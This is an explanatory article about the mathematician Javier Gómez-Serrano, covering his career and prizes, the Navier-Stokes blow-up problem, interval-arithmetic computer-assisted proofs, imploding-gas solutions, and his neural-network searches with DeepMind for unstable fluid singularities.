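# Javier Gómez-Serrano and his work on fluid equations, computer-assisted proofs and AI

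## His career and the question about fluids behind it

Javier Gómez-Serrano (Madrid, 1985) is a Spanish mathematician at Brown University. He studies whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down, meaning that a flow that starts out smooth reaches a moment when the equations give an infinite speed or an infinitely abrupt change of speed. He became known for computer-assisted proofs, in which a computer verifies some steps with guaranteed error bounds. He later began working with AI. He has worked with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Google DeepMind to search for breakdowns using neural networks, and with Terence Tao and DeepMind on AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a scoring function is used to select the best.

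In September 2026, others solved the best-known problem in Gómez-Serrano's field, which concerns the Navier-Stokes equations. Their approach came from his doctoral supervisor's research.

As a student, he could have become either a mathematician or an engineer. Gómez Serrano's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists two five-year degrees from the Universidad Politécnica de Cataluña in Barcelona, both from 2009, one in mathematics and one in telecommunication engineering. He ranked first in his class in engineering and third in mathematics. In 2003 he won gold medals in the Spanish mathematics and chemistry olympiads and went to the International Mathematical Olympiad in Tokyo. He also entered programming contests every year from 2004 to 2008, taught C++ at a Barcelona secondary school, and worked as a software engineering intern at Google in Dublin in 2008. His engineering project, done with a group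 in Lausanne, was partly mathematical and dealt with a model of how opinions spread when people listen only to those who already nearly agree with them.

He then moved to Madrid and began working on fluids. At the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid he completed a master's degree in 2010, with a thesis on the thin layer of fluid next to a wall, and a doctorate in July 2013. The university chose his doctoral thesis, *Analytical and Computer-assisted proofs in incompressible fluids*, as the year's best in mathematics. Diego Córdoba supervised both theses. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported that Córdoba and a younger colleague, Luis Martínez-Zoroa, later worked out the method of "forcing" that the 2026 proofs rely on. Gómez-Serrano used a different approach in his own search, so his connection to that method is through his training under Córdoba,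 not co-authorship.

After Madrid he went to Princeton, where he was an instructor from 2013 and an assistant professor from 2016 to 2020. He divided the next two years between the University of Barcelona, where he was a distinguished researcher and, briefly in 2022, a full professor, and Brown, where he was a visiting professor. He joined Brown permanently in 2022 as an associate professor. Several web pages still give that outdated title, but Brown University's profile *From the Lab* (August 2026) lists him as Professor of Mathematics.

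His biographies also disagree about his time at "CRM", because two institutes share those initials. The Centre de Recerca Matemàtica, near Barcelona, lists him as an affiliated researcher from 2020 to 2022 in *Javier Gómez Serrano collaborates with Terence Tao and DeepMind*. The other CRM is in Montreal. The Mathematical Council of the Americas' *MCA 2025 Prize Winner* places him there before he joined Brown, but he joined Brown first. His CV, which he wrote when he was already at Brown, lists the Montreal post as a visiting professorship for the fall of 2024.

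### Prizes and grants

In 2017 he won the Vicent Caselles prize, the first of his larger prizes. The Real Sociedad Matemática Española and the foundation of the bank BBVA give the prize, worth 2,000 euros, each year to seven young mathematicians who are Spanish or trained in Spain. According to Fundación BBVA (2017), he won it for his work with the Fields medallist Charles Fefferman and others on how sea waves break. The foundation added that this work brings mathematicians closer to solving one of the million-dollar "millennium problems". That seems overstated, because the theorem is about the surface between water and air, and the millennium problem about fluids doesn't involve a surface.

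In 2018 he also won the Antonio Valle Prize for the best Spanish applied mathematician under 33. The committee of SeMA, the Spanish society for applied mathematics, singled out the same theorem on waves and a companion result that surface tension does not prevent the breakdown. It also praised his command of numerical computation and his leading role in computer-assisted proofs. He received the Antonio Ambrosetti Medal, named after an early professor at SISSA, a research school in Trieste, in 2023 and the Aisenstadt Chair of the Montreal institute in 2024. Princeton gave him a teaching award in 2015.

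Gómez-Serrano won two more prizes in 2025. One was the MCA Prize from the Mathematical Council of the Americas, whose notice describes his fields and his work on AlphaEvolve but does not tie the award to a particular theorem. The other was the R. E. Moore Prize, which the journal *Reliable Computing* gives for applications of interval analysis, or calculation with intervals certain to contain the true number. According to the journal's *Ninth Ramon E. Moore Prize (2025)*, the award was for "Smooth imploding solutions for 3D compressible fluids", by Buckmaster, Gonzalo Cao-Labora and Gómez-Serrano. He told the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica that the prize was "the highest distinction within this community" and that the paper had begun as Cao-Labora's undergraduate thesis.

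The largest grant on Gómez Serrano's CV is a 1,485,000-euro Starting Grant from the European Research Council. The CV lists its term as 2020 to 2025, but he says on his homepage that he held it only until 2022, the year he left Barcelona. He shares a $1,337,169 grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for 2023 to 2026 with four colleagues, including Buckmaster and Ching-Yao Lai, his co-authors on the first neural-network search. He also has a $226,333 NSF grant of his own. He had earlier turned down an NSF CAREER award, a grant for younger faculty.

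### The equations

Engineers and forecasters use the Navier-Stokes equations for air over a wing, blood in a vein and currents in the ocean. They are Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, rewritten for a substance whose parts slide past one another. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with its density set to 1, they read

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

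Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point and time. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. It has two terms because a parcel can speed up either when the flow changes at its location or when it drifts to a place where the flow is faster. The right side contains the forces. The pressure $p$ pushes fluid from areas of high pressure to areas of low pressure. The viscosity $\nu$ is internal friction, and its term evens out differences in velocity between neighbouring parcels. The term $f$ is any outside force, such as a hand stirring the water. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible, so as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it.

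Setting $\nu = 0$ gives the Euler equations, which describe an ideal fluid, one without friction. If $f = 0$, the flow is unforced, and the fluid moves only because of how it was moving at the start; otherwise it is forced. Gases need a version in which the density can vary, and the paper on implosions studies that version.

### How a solution can become infinite

A much smaller equation shows what a breakdown looks like. Suppose a quantity $u$ grows at a rate equal to its own square, $u' = u^2$. Then $1/u$ falls at the constant rate 1. If $1/u$ starts at $T$, it reaches zero at time $T$, and so

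$$u(t) = \frac{1}{T-t}.$$

With $T = 1$, the quantity is 1 at the start, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and it has no value at time 1. Under ordinary exponential growth, $u' = u$, the quantity gets very large but is finite at every moment. Squaring the right-hand side, to give $u' = u^2$, makes it grow without bound as time approaches a finite value.

The fluid equations contain something like that square, since the velocity occurs twice in the term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$. In one dimension, without pressure, viscosity or outside force, they reduce to $\partial u/\partial t + u\,\partial u/\partial x = 0$, which means that every parcel keeps its own speed. Let $w = -\partial u/\partial x$ measure how steeply the speed drops ahead of a parcel. Differentiating the equation and following the parcel gives $w' = w^2$, so here the resemblance is exact. Wherever fast fluid is behind slow fluid,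 the fast fluid catches up and the steepness becomes infinite at a time that one can calculate in advance, although the speed stays finite.

A singularity, or blow-up, is a time at which some quantity in an initially smooth solution, such as the velocity or its gradient, becomes infinite.

In a three-dimensional incompressible fluid, two effects missing from the example work against blow-up. Pressure pushes fluid sideways when it is about to pile up, and viscosity reduces steep differences in velocity. Adding a crude friction term to the example gives $u' = u^2 - \nu u$. Solutions that start below $\nu$ now decay to zero, while those that start above $\nu$ still blow up. It is much harder to tell whether the squared term can ever cause blow-up in a real three-dimensional flow, because the flow has infinitely many quantities that act on each other at once.

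Gómez-Serrano calls singularities "the central piece of any differential equation" and draws a comparison with the quadratic equations taught in school. The sign of $b^2 - 4ac$ determines whether $ax^2 + bx + c = 0$ has a real solution. Partial differential equations, the kind that govern fluids, have no such test, so mathematicians have to work through them one at a time and don't always succeed.

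Water does not reach infinite speed. The equations average over the motion of molecules, so a singularity would mark a place where that average no longer describes the fluid. "For me this is just about understanding how the world works," Gómez-Serrano told Brown University, after joking that there are far easier ways to make a million dollars.

### The million-dollar problem

The million dollars come from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 put up that sum for each of its Millennium Prize Problems. The one on fluids concerns the incompressible Navier-Stokes equations in three dimensions. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* put it as a yes-or-no question: prove that the solutions always stay smooth, or find one case in which they do not. That is how most people remember it, but the official text is less tidy. Fefferman, Gómez-Serrano's co-author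 on the breaking waves, wrote it, and it offers the prize for a proof of any one of four statements:

- A: in unbounded space, with no outside force, every smooth starting flow has a solution that stays smooth forever.
- B: the same for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- C: in unbounded space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no solution stays smooth forever.
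- D: the same as C for periodic flows.

In A and C, the flow must also approach zero far away and have finite energy. None of the four has walls, so a blow-up at the edge of a container would not count.

The force in C and D has to be smooth because a force that itself became infinite could make the solutions of any equation break down, and we would learn nothing about fluids. A and B set the force to zero, while C and D allow one, so A and C could both be true. Without a force, solutions might always stay smooth, but some carefully chosen smooth force might still drive one to a singularity.

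Most experts leave the force out when they state the problem because they assume it makes no difference. In the small equation, that assumption holds. With a constant force of 1, the equation becomes $u' = u^2 + 1$, and its solution starting from rest is $u = \tan t$, which becomes infinite at about $t = 1.57$. If the force is switched off at $t = 1$, when $u$ has reached about 1.56, the solution still blows up, at about $t = 1.64$. The solution after $t = 1$ is unforced, so a forced blow-up in this equation also gives an unforced one.

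That isn't guaranteed for a fluid. The force may have to keep acting on the flow until the singularity forms, and if it stops sooner, viscosity may smooth the flow out again. Whether a forced blow-up leads to an unforced one is therefore a separate question.

This distinction became important on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a proof by one of its internal AI systems that a singularity can form in finite time. The problem had still been open when Brown published its profile of Gómez-Serrano thirteen days earlier. The proof establishes C and D, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported, and it starts from a fluid at rest, like the example with the tangent. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so anyone can check the mathematics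 without taking the company's word for it. The proof needs the force, so it does not decide A or B or give the kind of blow-up Gómez-Serrano had been looking for, in a fluid that nobody pushes.

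## Proofs that a computer helps to complete

In many of Gómez-Serrano's proofs, mathematicians do one part and a computer does the rest. *Computer-assisted proofs in PDE* (Gómez-Serrano, 2018), a survey of the method for partial differential equations, explains how the work is divided. The mathematicians first show that the theorem follows if certain inequalities hold. The computer then verifies the inequalities, of which there may be thousands, or only a few very messy ones.

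### Why a simulation is not a proof

An ordinary simulation can suggest that a flow blows up but can't prove it, because it replaces the fluid with finitely many numbers and rounds the result of every operation. Gómez-Serrano illustrates the effect of rounding with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000. A program gives 14.3927267228648 if it adds the largest terms first and 14.3927267228658 if it adds the smallest first, and neither answer is exactly right. An error in the twelfth decimal place rarely matters to an engineer, but near a singularity small errors can grow along with the solution. A huge computed value also doesn't show whether the true solution becomes infinite or only very large.

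Interval arithmetic, whose theory Ramon Moore developed, replaces each number with an interval certain to contain it. For example, [1, 2] + [3, 4] = [4, 6], because adding a number from the first interval to one from the second always gives a sum between 4 and 6. The computer rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so rounding widens the interval but never excludes the true number. If the computed interval for a quantity is [0.3, 0.5], the computation proves that the quantity is positive.

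The drawback is that intervals can become too wide to be useful. For $x$ in [−1, 1], the expression $1 - x^2$ takes values in [0, 1]. If the program computes it as $1 - x\cdot x$, it treats the two $x$'s as unrelated and returns [0, 2]. The equivalent form $(1+x)(1-x)$ gives [0, 4]. All three intervals contain every true value, but only the first is as narrow as possible. Much of the work therefore goes into choosing formulas well and cutting the region into small pieces.

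Intervals can also prove that something exists. Suppose we want to show that $x^2 = 2$ has a root in [1.41, 1.42]. At the midpoint, 1.415, the function $x^2 - 2$ equals 0.002225. Its slope is $2x$, which lies in [2.82, 2.84] over the whole interval. Moving left from the midpoint, the function must therefore reach zero after a distance between 0.002225/2.84 and 0.002225/2.82, which puts the root in

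$$1.415 - \frac{0.002225}{[2.82,\,2.84]} \subset [1.41421,\ 1.41422].$$

This is one step of the interval Newton method. The result lies inside the starting interval, so the function reaches zero there. The slope is positive throughout the interval, so it reaches zero only once. We know this root to within one unit in the fifth decimal place, although the calculation never produced $\sqrt2$ itself.

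### The same idea for a differential equation

In a differential equation the unknown is a whole function $u$. Write the equation as $F(u) = 0$. A standard proof that a solution exists then goes like this:

1. Compute an approximate solution $\bar u$. Any method will do, including a neural network, because the later steps don't depend on where $\bar u$ came from.
2. Bound the residual $F(\bar u)$, the amount by which $\bar u$ fails to satisfy the equation. Call the bound $\varepsilon$.
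3. Linearise the equation around $\bar u$, which means keeping only the terms proportional to a small correction $v$. Find a number $K$ such that solving this simpler equation enlarges an error by a factor of at most $K$.
4. Bound the terms left out in step 3. In equations with a squared term, like those of fluids, they are at most $M$ times the square of the size of $v$.
5. Rewrite the exact equation for the correction as $v = G(v)$. If $4K^2M\varepsilon < 1$, then $G$ sends every correction of size up to $2K\varepsilon$ to another one in that range, and it brings any two of them closer together. Applying $G$ again and again therefore leads to a single $v$ that $G$ leaves fixed, and $\bar u + v$ is a true solution.

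This scheme also applies to the square root of 2. With $\bar u = 1.415$, we have $\varepsilon = 0.002225$, $K \approx 0.353$ and $M = 1$, so $4K^2M\varepsilon$ is about 0.001 and a true root lies within 0.0016 of 1.415. For a fluid, $K$ is usually the hard part. If errors can grow a lot under the linearised equation, the residual has to be extremely small. Other mathematicians have used fixed-point arguments of this kind for periodic solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, according to *Existence of analytic non-convex V-states* (2024), which also contains a computer-assisted proof.

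Gómez-Serrano says computers can also bound difficult integrals and locate the eigenvalues of an operator, the numbers that often determine whether a solution is stable. He told the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica that pencil and paper are "very limited" when the solutions are not small and the calculation needs actual quantities. Mathematicians can often use rough estimates close to a solution they already know, but they need actual numbers when they are far from one.

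### Folding waves and a rotating pattern

The Muskat problem is about two fluids of different densities in porous ground, such as those in an oil well. The boundary between them is stable as long as the lighter fluid lies above the heavier one everywhere. If the boundary becomes vertical somewhere and then folds over, heavy fluid lies above light fluid there and the motion becomes unstable.

Gómez-Serrano and Granero-Belinchón (2013), in *On turning waves for the inhomogeneous Muskat problem*, proved that walls can affect whether a boundary curve folds over. Some curves fold over in a layer of finite depth but, at least for a short time, not in a layer of infinite depth. Folding over is milder than a blow-up of the velocity, because the slope of the boundary becomes infinite but the curve itself stays smooth.

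Their proof starts from an explicit curve that is already vertical at one point. Whether it folds over or recoils depends on the sign of a single integral, negative for folding and positive for recoiling. The computer found about −0.01368 with walls and 0.02122 without, enclosing each value in an interval less than a ten-millionth wide. Close to the vertical point the integrand has the form 0/0, so the authors first had to cancel the common factors there. When the grid was too coarse, the intervals contained zero, so the sign remained unknown. A grid parameter of 8,192 was enough, and the run took 2.96 seconds on an ordinary PC. The inequalities are strict, so they still hold if the curve changes slightly, and the theorem therefore covers a family of curves.

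The same paper considers ground with two layers that let fluid through at different rates. Gómez-Serrano reports that the program determined the outcome for 97.14% of the range of depths and rates examined. In the remaining 2.86%, the integral was too close to zero for the program to decide. When interval arithmetic isn't precise enough, it gives no answer rather than a wrong one.

For the surface quasi-geostrophic (SQG) equation, he looked for a smooth solution that lasts forever rather than one that develops a singularity. The equation is a simplified model of how temperature moves in the atmosphere and ocean. Much of its appeal is that it is two-dimensional but resembles the three-dimensional Euler equations. Circular patterns are trivial examples of lasting solutions because they stand still. In *Global smooth solutions for the inviscid SQG equation*, Castro, Córdoba and Gómez-Serrano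 (2016) constructed the first nontrivial examples, which rotate at constant speed and have threefold symmetry and finite energy.

The construction begins with a circular pattern that equals 1 out to radius 0.95 and falls smoothly to 0 at radius 1. By a theorem of Crandall and Rabinowitz, non-circular solutions branch off from it at a particular rotation speed if, to first order, exactly one three-lobed distortion can rotate at that speed without changing shape. The speed is an eigenvalue, and no formula gives it. It must be a real number to make sense as a speed. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs here, and the computer's bounds allowed only one eigenvalue in a small disc, so that eigenvalue had to be real. Individual bounds took from about four to more than nine hours on an eight-core desktop.

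"Smooth" here means having four continuous derivatives, as *Unstable vortices, sharp non-uniqueness with forcing, and global smooth solutions* (2025) notes in crediting the three with the first such family. That paper adds smooth solutions to a wider class of equations. These solutions exist for all time and neither rotate nor travel.

Gómez-Serrano has also used these methods outside fluids, to study the eigenvalues that determine the pure tones of a drum. In *Any three eigenvalues do not determine a triangle*, Gómez-Serrano and Orriols (2019) proved that two different triangles can have the same first, second and fourth eigenvalues. Three eigenvalues therefore do not always identify a triangle, even though three numbers are enough to fix its shape and size. Their result does not settle whether the first three eigenvalues are enough. He has also worked with Dahne and Hou on the eigenvalues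 of other polygons.

### Gases that implode

The paper that won the Moore Prize, *Smooth imploding solutions for 3D compressible fluids* (Buckmaster, Cao-Labora and Gómez-Serrano, 2022), proves that a gas can implode with no outside force, in a flow that is smooth until the moment of collapse. In an implosion, gas rushes towards a point, where its speed and density both become infinite. Gas flows usually break down by forming shocks instead, in which speed and density stay finite but change infinitely abruptly. The result does not bear directly on the Clay problem, which concerns incompressible fluids, because the density of such a fluid cannot rise.

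The pressure in their gas is proportional to $\rho^\gamma$, where $\rho$ is the density and $\gamma$, the adiabatic exponent, depends on the gas. $\gamma$ is 5/3 for gases of single atoms, such as helium, and 7/5 for gases of two-atom molecules, such as oxygen and nitrogen.

In 1942 Guderley described an implosion that already contains a shock. Merle, Raphaël, Rodnianski and Szeftel found the first smooth implosions, in work that began with *On the implosion of a three dimensional compressible fluid* (2019). They proved that such implosions exist for "almost every" $\gamma$, meaning that any exceptions have zero total length. Their argument did not cover $\gamma = 5/3$, the value for helium. For any other particular gas, the result depended on a condition that they had not proved, though it could be checked numerically. Buckmaster and colleagues proved that smooth implosions exist for every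 $\gamma > 1$.

#### The profile

Both groups look for a flow that keeps the same shape while it shrinks. If $R$ is the distance from the centre and $T$ the time of collapse, the speed is

$$u(R,t) = \frac{1}{r}\,(T-t)^{\frac1r-1}\;U\!\left(\frac{R}{(T-t)^{1/r}}\right),$$

and the speed of sound, which depends only on the density, has the same form. The fixed shape $U$ is the self-similar profile, and the number $r > 1$ sets how fast it shrinks. For $\gamma = 7/5$ and $r \approx 1.0794$, the values in one of the paper's diagrams, the pattern gets about 8.4 times narrower whenever the time left falls to a tenth. Speeds rise by about 18%, and density grows by a factor of about 2.3.

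Substituting this form into the Euler equations removes time as a separate variable. In a spherical flow, the only remaining variable is the ratio $R/(T-t)^{1/r}$, so the partial differential equations reduce to two ordinary differential equations. *A new class of Euler explosions* (2026) traces all known Euler implosions to radial self-similar solutions of this kind.

A solution of the two ordinary differential equations is a curve in a plane whose coordinates are the rescaled speed and the rescaled speed of sound. To describe a whole gas, the curve must run smoothly from a point $P_0$, which represents the centre, to a point $P_\infty$, which represents great distances. On the way it must cross a line where a denominator in the equations is zero, and it can do so only at a point $P_s$ where the numerator is zero too. For most values of $r$, the right smooth curve through $P_s$ does not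 reach $P_0$.

The proof uses "shooting" to find a suitable $r$. The curve misses $P_0$ on opposite sides at the two ends of a certain range of $r$. It moves continuously as $r$ changes, so it hits $P_0$ for some value in between.

#### What the computer verified

To determine which side the curve passes on, the proof constructs barrier curves and shows that the solution can't cross them. This requires determining the signs of long algebraic expressions for all $\gamma$ at once. For large $\gamma$, the proof uses $1/\gamma$ as the variable, so that a finite interval covers every value up to infinity. The program evaluates an expression over a small box of parameters. If the resulting interval has a definite sign, the box is done. Otherwise, the program halves the box and repeats the test on each half. It would have failed if a box had shrunk to a width of $10^{-10}$, but none did. The longest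 reported run took 31 hours.

For $\gamma = 7/5$ the computer also calculated 10,000 pairs of power series coefficients with rigorous error bounds. The coefficients reach about $10^{46770}$ in size, and determining their signs required 2,000 binary digits of precision. In all these checks the computer determined signs, and none of them starts from an approximate profile with a small residual.

#### Viscosity and loss of symmetry

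The power series is needed for the compressible Navier-Stokes equations. Viscosity has more effect on an imploding pattern as the pattern narrows, but it slows the gas less as the gas gets denser. The effect of density is stronger if $r > 2\gamma/(\gamma+1)$, a threshold of about 1.167 for $\gamma = 7/5$, so the profile with $r \approx 1.0794$ can't be used here. With the help of the power series, Buckmaster and colleagues found infinitely many more profiles, with $r$ approaching about 1.191.

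They used these to build implosions in a viscous gas with $\gamma = 7/5$, where the density is positive everywhere and approaches a constant far away. Merle and his co-authors had already covered almost every $\gamma$ up to about 2.15, but in their solutions the density decays to zero far away. The constant density far away rules out a near-vacuum there as the cause of the collapse.

Chen, Shkoller and Vicol (2026), in *Smooth and stable Euler implosions*, cite numerical work by Anxo Biasi suggesting that a typical small disturbance to these implosions, even a spherical one, makes the gas form a shock before it can implode. *Self-similar imploding solutions of the 1D compressible Euler equations* (2026) also notes that computed implosions tend to form a shock first. A direct simulation would therefore probably miss a solution that the proof shows exists. Chen and colleagues have since found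 smooth implosions that withstand small spherical disturbances, provided the pressure at the centre is zero. The gas in their solutions has varying entropy, and exact formulas replace the search for $r$.

Perfect spherical symmetry is also rare. Cao-Labora, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2023), in *Non-radial implosion for compressible Euler and Navier-Stokes*, showed that a gas can implode without it, both in unbounded space and in a periodic box, as Merle and his co-authors had expected. They cut off a spherical profile far from the centre and add a small disturbance of any shape. Relative to the shrinking pattern, all but finitely many kinds of disturbance die out, and they choose the starting flow so that the rest never dominate. This required a new inequality for the profiles, to control disturbances that vary with direction. Without viscosity, the result holds for every $\gamma > 1$.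 With viscosity, it covers 7/5 and almost every $\gamma$ below about 2.15, but still not the value for helium. Placing copies far apart can also make a gas implode at several points at once.

### Can anyone check such a proof?

A referee can read an argument line by line but can't redo a 31-hour calculation by hand. In response to the worry about numerical error, Gómez-Serrano says the proof needs inequalities, not exact values. Repeating the calculation on another machine may give slightly different intervals, but that doesn't matter as long as the signs are the same.

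Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding errors, but if a programmer types in the wrong formula, it will give rigorous bounds for that formula instead. Buckmaster and colleagues published their code with the paper and compared its functions with a separate version in Mathematica, which isn't rigorous but should expose most wrong formulas. They also split the code into many small, simple functions to make it easier to read, although this made it slower. A reader still has to trust the interval library and the hardware, or replace them and run everything again.

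The main argument fills nearly a hundred pages before the appendices, and most of it is traditional mathematics that a person has to read, so it may be harder to check than the code.

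## Neural networks that search for singularities

A computer-assisted proof often starts from an approximate solution that is accurate enough to guarantee a true solution nearby. Many of the singularities that might occur in fluids had no known approximate solution. Gómez-Serrano and three colleagues began using neural networks to look for such solutions, and the work grew into his project with Google DeepMind.

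### How a network finds a self-similar profile

The networks look for self-similar profiles, like those of the imploding gases. If the singularity forms at time 1, the velocity has the form

$$u(x,t) = (1-t)^{\lambda}\,U(y), \qquad y = \frac{x}{(1-t)^{1+\lambda}}.$$

Both the shape $U$ and the number $\lambda$ are unknown. The pattern's width is proportional to $(1-t)^{1+\lambda}$, so $\lambda$, the blow-up rate, determines how fast the pattern shrinks.

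Burgers' equation, the one-dimensional example in which every parcel keeps its own speed, is simple enough to solve by hand. Substituting the form above removes time and leaves

$$-\lambda U + \big((1+\lambda)y + U\big)\,U' = 0.$$

One family of solutions is $y = -U - |U|^{1/\lambda}U$, with one solution for each positive $\lambda$. The solution is smooth only if $1/\lambda$ is an even whole number, so the smooth solutions have rates $\lambda$ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on. Only these rates matter for a flow that starts smooth, because its profile must also be smooth.

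For flows in two or three dimensions, nobody can solve the corresponding equations by hand. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) replaces the unknown shape with a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers. Given a position $y$, the formula returns a guess for $U(y)$. A computer can differentiate the formula exactly, put the result into the equation and calculate the residual. Training adjusts the numbers to make the average squared residual over many points small. Training needs no measurements or simulations of a fluid.

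The training loss has two further terms. One fixes the size of the solution at some point to exclude a fluid at rest, which also satisfies the equations exactly. The other penalises steep changes in the residual near the origin. With the wrong $\lambda$ the shape is not smooth there and the residual has a spike. Reducing the penalty therefore moves $\lambda$ towards an allowed value, so the same training run finds both the shape and the rate.

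### Euler flow beside a wall

Wang, Lai, Gómez-Serrano and Buckmaster (2022), in *Asymptotic self-similar blow-up profile*, applied the method to a well-known candidate for a singularity. Guo Luo and Thomas Hou had simulated an ideal fluid, symmetric about an axis, next to a cylindrical wall. The maximum vorticity (a measure of how fast the fluid spins locally) grew by a factor of 300 million. This was strong evidence for a singularity, but the simulation did not give the singularity's exact shape.

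Very close to the wall, its curvature stops mattering and the flow obeys the simpler Boussinesq equations, which describe a two-dimensional fluid driven by differences in temperature. The team used five small networks, one each for the two components of velocity, the vorticity and the two components of the temperature gradient. They trained the networks on 10,000 points, with more near the origin because the training otherwise tended to get stuck on a wrong answer. The result was a smooth profile with $\lambda \approx 1.917$. Luo and Hou's simulations, which used a quite different method, had suggested about 1.9.

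The network's residuals were about 100,000 times smaller than the solution, but still too large for a proof. Jiajie Chen and Hou later proved, with computer assistance, that this singularity forms. The wall is essential to it, so their proof left open whether a singularity can form in a fluid without walls.

### Why a simulation misses unstable singularities

Burgers' equation also shows what makes a singularity unstable. Suppose the fluid starts with speed $u$ at the position $x = -u - u^5$. Each parcel keeps its speed, so at time $t$ it has reached $x = -(1-t)u - u^5$, and the flow follows the profile with $\lambda = 1/4$ all the way to the singularity. With a slightly different start, $x = -u - 0.001u^3 - u^5$, the flow ends up following the profile with $\lambda = 1/2$ instead. This is because $u$ is tiny near the singular point, so the $u^3$ term eventually becomes much larger than the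 $u^5$ term, despite its factor of 0.001.

The profile with $\lambda = 1/4$ is unstable because a flow reaches it only if the coefficient of $u^3$ is exactly zero. An ordinary simulation makes a rounding error at each time step, which is enough to push the flow away from the profile. A PINN avoids this problem by solving for the profile directly, without time steps.

In Burgers' equation, the disturbed flow still blows up, but in a different way. In a fluid without walls, a disturbed flow may not blow up at all. Wang and Blackwell (2025) explain in *Discovering new solutions to century-old problems in fluid dynamics* that mathematicians believed the Euler and Navier-Stokes equations have no stable singularities when there are no walls. If that is right, any singularity there is unstable, and a simulation would probably miss it.

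Unstable singularities also seemed more likely to survive viscosity. Viscosity acts most strongly on narrow patterns, and in the known families the more unstable profiles have a smaller $\lambda$ and shrink more slowly. Ordinary viscosity becomes negligible near the singularity only if the profile's width shrinks more slowly than the square root of the time left, which means $\lambda < -1/2$. The plan was to find an Euler singularity that meets this condition and then treat viscosity as a small error, as Merle and his co-authors had done for gases. "The natural path to Navier-Stokes would be to go through Euler," Gómez-Serrano told Scientific American in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*.

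The 2022 paper tested the idea on the Córdoba-Córdoba-Fontelos (CCF) equation, a one-dimensional model with optional friction of adjustable strength $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 2$ corresponds to ordinary viscosity. Mathematicians knew that singularities occur for $\alpha$ below 1/2 and not for $\alpha$ of 1 or more, but they didn't know what happens in between. A profile should survive the friction if $(1+\lambda)\alpha < 1$. For the stable profile, with $\lambda \approx 1.18$, this means $\alpha$ below about 0.46. The network also found an unstable profile with $\lambda \approx 0.606$, which should survive up to about 0.62. Wang and colleagues presented it as the first unstable profile for this equation, but in 2025 the enlarged team credited Jens Eggers and Marco Fontelos with discovering it.

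### The DeepMind project

In June 2025 Gómez-Serrano said that the project with DeepMind was three years old and had a team of 20. Its main paper came out that September, with 22 authors, including Cao-Labora, his co-author on the imploding gases. Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, searched three sets of equations:

| Equations | Profiles already known | New profiles | Largest residual |
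|---|---|---|---|
| CCF, the one-dimensional model | Stable, first unstable | Second unstable | About $10^{-13}$ for the known two, $10^{-7}$ for the new one |
| Incompressible porous media (IPM), for fluid in soil or rock, with a wall | None | Stable, first three unstable | $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| Boussinesq, with a wall | Stable | First three unstable | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |

The team also found a candidate for a fourth unstable Boussinesq profile but could not reliably determine its blow-up rate. The new CCF profile has $\lambda \approx 0.470$, which would extend the range of friction in which singularities can form to about 0.68.

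#### Getting the residuals down

Much of the improvement came from building known facts about the solutions into the networks. For the Boussinesq vorticity, for example, the team multiplied the network's output by one factor that gives it the right symmetry and another that makes it decay at the right rate far away, so training had to find only the remaining part. The team also used facts learned from the experiments. In early runs, the solutions appeared to vanish faster near the origin than symmetry requires, so the team factored that behaviour out and rewrote the equations for what was left.

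They also changed the way of finding $\lambda$. Adjusting it along with the network's other numbers worked for stable profiles but was unreliable for unstable ones. For Boussinesq, smoothness at the origin gives an exact relation,

$$\lambda = -3 - 2\,\frac{\partial U_1}{\partial y_1}(0,0),$$

where $U_1$ is the velocity along the wall. The program could therefore read the rate off its current solution and update it during training. Another method fixes $\lambda$, trains the network, and uses the remaining residual to choose a better value.

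Standard training methods, which follow the slope of the loss downhill, stalled at residuals that were too large. The team used the Gauss-Newton method, which approximates each residual by a linear function of the network's adjustable numbers and solves for the step that reduces all the residuals together. This requires a matrix with a row and a column for every adjustable number. For a network with 10,000 of them, the matrix has 100 million entries, which a computer can handle, but for a large language model it would be far too large. For the first unstable CCF profile, the method reduced the residual to about $10^{-8}$ in roughly three hours on one graphics processor.

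They then trained a second network to correct the first. The correction is tiny, so its square is negligible and the equation for it is almost linear. It also oscillates rapidly, so they built sines and cosines of about the right frequency into the second network. This reduced the CCF residuals by another five orders of magnitude, to about $10^{-13}$, the limit set by the processor's rounding errors. The new CCF profile was harder because its slopes are very steep. A follow-up, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), reports near-machine precision for steep profiles of this kind.

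Wang and Blackwell compare the project's largest errors to predicting the Earth's diameter to within a few centimetres. The comparison is loose, because the distance to a true solution can be much larger than the residual.

#### A pattern in the rates

For each profile the team looked for directions in which a small disturbance grows. The $n$-th unstable profile had $n$ of them, among disturbances with the same symmetry. This suggests that they had not skipped any profiles, although they searched only for disturbances that grow without oscillating. The rates also followed a pattern:

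$$\lambda_n \approx 1 + \frac{1}{1.4187n + 1.0863}\ \text{(Boussinesq)}, \qquad \lambda_n \approx \frac{1}{1.1459n + 0.9723}\ \text{(IPM)}.$$

Burgers' equation has an exact formula of the same type, $\lambda_n = 1/(2n+2)$. The two new formulas were each fitted to only a handful of profiles, and nobody has derived them from the equations, but they are useful as starting guesses for the next search. No clear pattern emerged for CCF.

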